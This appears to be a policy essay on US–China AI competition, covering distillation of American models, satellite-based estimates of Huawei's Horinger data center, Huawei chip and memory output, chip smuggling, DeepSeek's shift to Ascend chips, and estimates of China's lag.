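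American officials say that Chinese companies do the same with American models. In September 2026, The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that three US security agencies had accused DeepSeek and five others of distillation on an "industrial scale". Sources disagree about how much this helped. In a November 2026 Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, an unnamed US official said Washington considered distillation the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

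If the official is right, distillation supports the claim that compute drives capability, because someone had to train the teacher model on a lot of chips. But it also weakens chip controls, because a Chinese company can benefit from an American cluster by querying a model, without buying or renting any chips. American companies can respond by blocking suspicious accounts, which protects their lead in a way that BIS can't. Distillation also works best for followers. It lets a developer cheaply reproduce what the teacher model can already do, but a developer that wants to overtake the teacher must eventually pay for its own discoveries.

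### China's chips and data centers

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate its computing capacity. They counted the cooling units on the four buildings that seemed to be for AI and estimated, from the heat these units could remove, that the computers could use 286 megawatts of power. They used Huawei's sales to judge which chips were inside. They concluded that the three buildings in operation held about 113,000 Ascend chips, with the computing power of 81,000 H100s, though the true figure could plausibly be from 36,000 to 141,000.

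SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much. Yet Horinger is large enough to matter. At 30 percent utilisation, it could repeat V3's training in less than two days, and match the training compute of Grok 4 in about eight months:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (81,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.3) ≈ 2.1 × 10⁷ seconds

That is just within the nine months that Epoch AI considers the longest worthwhile run. The estimate assumes that Huawei could devote the entire site to one model and get chips in several buildings to work together. With Cottier and Bye's lower figure, the run would take a year and a half. Colossus 2 could finish the same run in 17 days, so its owner could try several ideas in the time Horinger would need for one.

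Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Each will do about a seventh as much work as Nvidia's B300, so the total computing power Huawei produces will be roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. They expect Huawei to remain about four years behind through 2030, mainly because China can't buy the lithography machines needed for the densest chips and probably won't have its own until after 2030. Huawei plans to compensate by making chips larger, linking thousands of them in one system and eventually stacking their circuits in layers.

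Memory is an even tighter limit for now. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that this ratio will fall to 11 in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. These are the best figures for judging whether export controls can keep a country short of compute, and they support the case for the controls, particularly those on chipmaking equipment and memory.

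The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) cites Huawei's weakness as a reason not to sell H200s to China. It calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Somala and Bye's estimates support this argument. They rate Huawei's newest chip at half an H100, so Huawei's 2026 output equals about 750,000 H100s, a quarter of what three million H200s would provide. But CFR overstates the gap when it adds that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That implies a gap of more than 200 to one, which is hard to reconcile with the ratio of 25 to one.

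China has other sources of chips besides Huawei. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts the American advantage in total compute at about seven to one, much less than Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in new production. The difference presumably reflects smuggling, other Chinese suppliers and years of legal purchases from Nvidia. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers brought $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. At $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips, about as many as at Horinger.

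China's older chips also make up a smaller share of the world's computing power each year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A country that could not add to its stock would see its share shrink quickly, even if it kept every chip it had.

### DeepSeek on Huawei's chips

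DeepSeek has had difficulty switching to Chinese chips. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still produced most of its tokens on Western hardware. Software is part of the problem. Epoch AI describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

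Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* nevertheless reports that Chinese chips have begun to run popular models and are starting to train them. In December 2026, TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* that Huawei's Ascend 950 already handled substantial traffic for one of DeepSeek's current models. Running a model is easier to move to Chinese chips than training one, because a company can divide its customers among many small groups of chips that don't have to work together.

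Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is plausible, along with leaked remarks by Liang about Huawei's hardware. The claim is at least arithmetically possible. Cottier and Bye rate Huawei's Ascend 910C at about three-quarters of an H100. If Meituan's chips performed like the 910C, the model used every parameter for every token, and Meituan followed the 20-token rule, training would take roughly four months at 30 percent utilisation. A mixture of experts like V3 would take far less time. It would be harder to keep 50,000 chips working together for that long with poor software.

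The controls have delayed DeepSeek, as their supporters hoped. But they have also given Chinese companies a reason to test Huawei's chips, report the faults and improve the software, which they had little reason to do while they could buy from Nvidia. The delay is evidence that denying chips works in the short run, but it doesn't show that the same controls will work as well once the Chinese tools are better.

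### How far behind China is

In spring 2025, RAND expected China to match the capabilities of American models by the end of the year. That forecast now looks too optimistic about China. In November 2026, Wang put the American lead at six to nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Wang's estimate fits the gap on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

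This lead is smaller than compute alone would predict. The compute used in the largest training runs doubles about every six months, so a country with a seventh of the compute should be about 16 months behind. This comparison is rough because Wang's seven-to-one ratio refers to total capacity, not the largest training runs. Still, China appears to make up about half of the expected delay by other means, which could include better methods, distillation, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Nobody has measured how much each contributes, so the gain should not be attributed entirely to Chinese engineers or to distillation.

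Comparing public models may also understate the US lead. OpenAI's loss data include an internal model that is clearly better than any it had released. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but they have published nothing comparable.

Chips may now also help the United States attract researchers. Wang notes that many Chinese researchers come to American companies partly for access to much more compute, as well as for higher pay and talented colleagues. If so, restricting China's access to chips gives its best researchers another reason to leave, and a visa policy that turns them away wastes some of that advantage.

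Some analysts think a gap in months is the wrong thing to measure. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are pursuing other kinds of progress, both because their industry is constrained and because Beijing wants them to. These include efficient models that anyone can download and run cheaply, and wide use of AI in the economy. For example, a factory that needs software to inspect parts gains little from a model that can prove new theorems.

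On this view, having the most capable model may matter less than American policy assumes, even if compute drives capability at the frontier. But Chinese companies chose efficiency partly because they were short of chips, and they might build much larger models if they could. Their interest in H200s suggests that they would like to have that option.

Competition over adoption is also harder to influence with chip controls. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the data centers that secure America's advantage in chips and cloud services also help Chinese models spread. A company in Brazil or Indonesia can download a Chinese model and run it on Nvidia chips without sending any hardware to China. The United States may keep its lead in computing power while much of the world uses that power to run Chinese AI.
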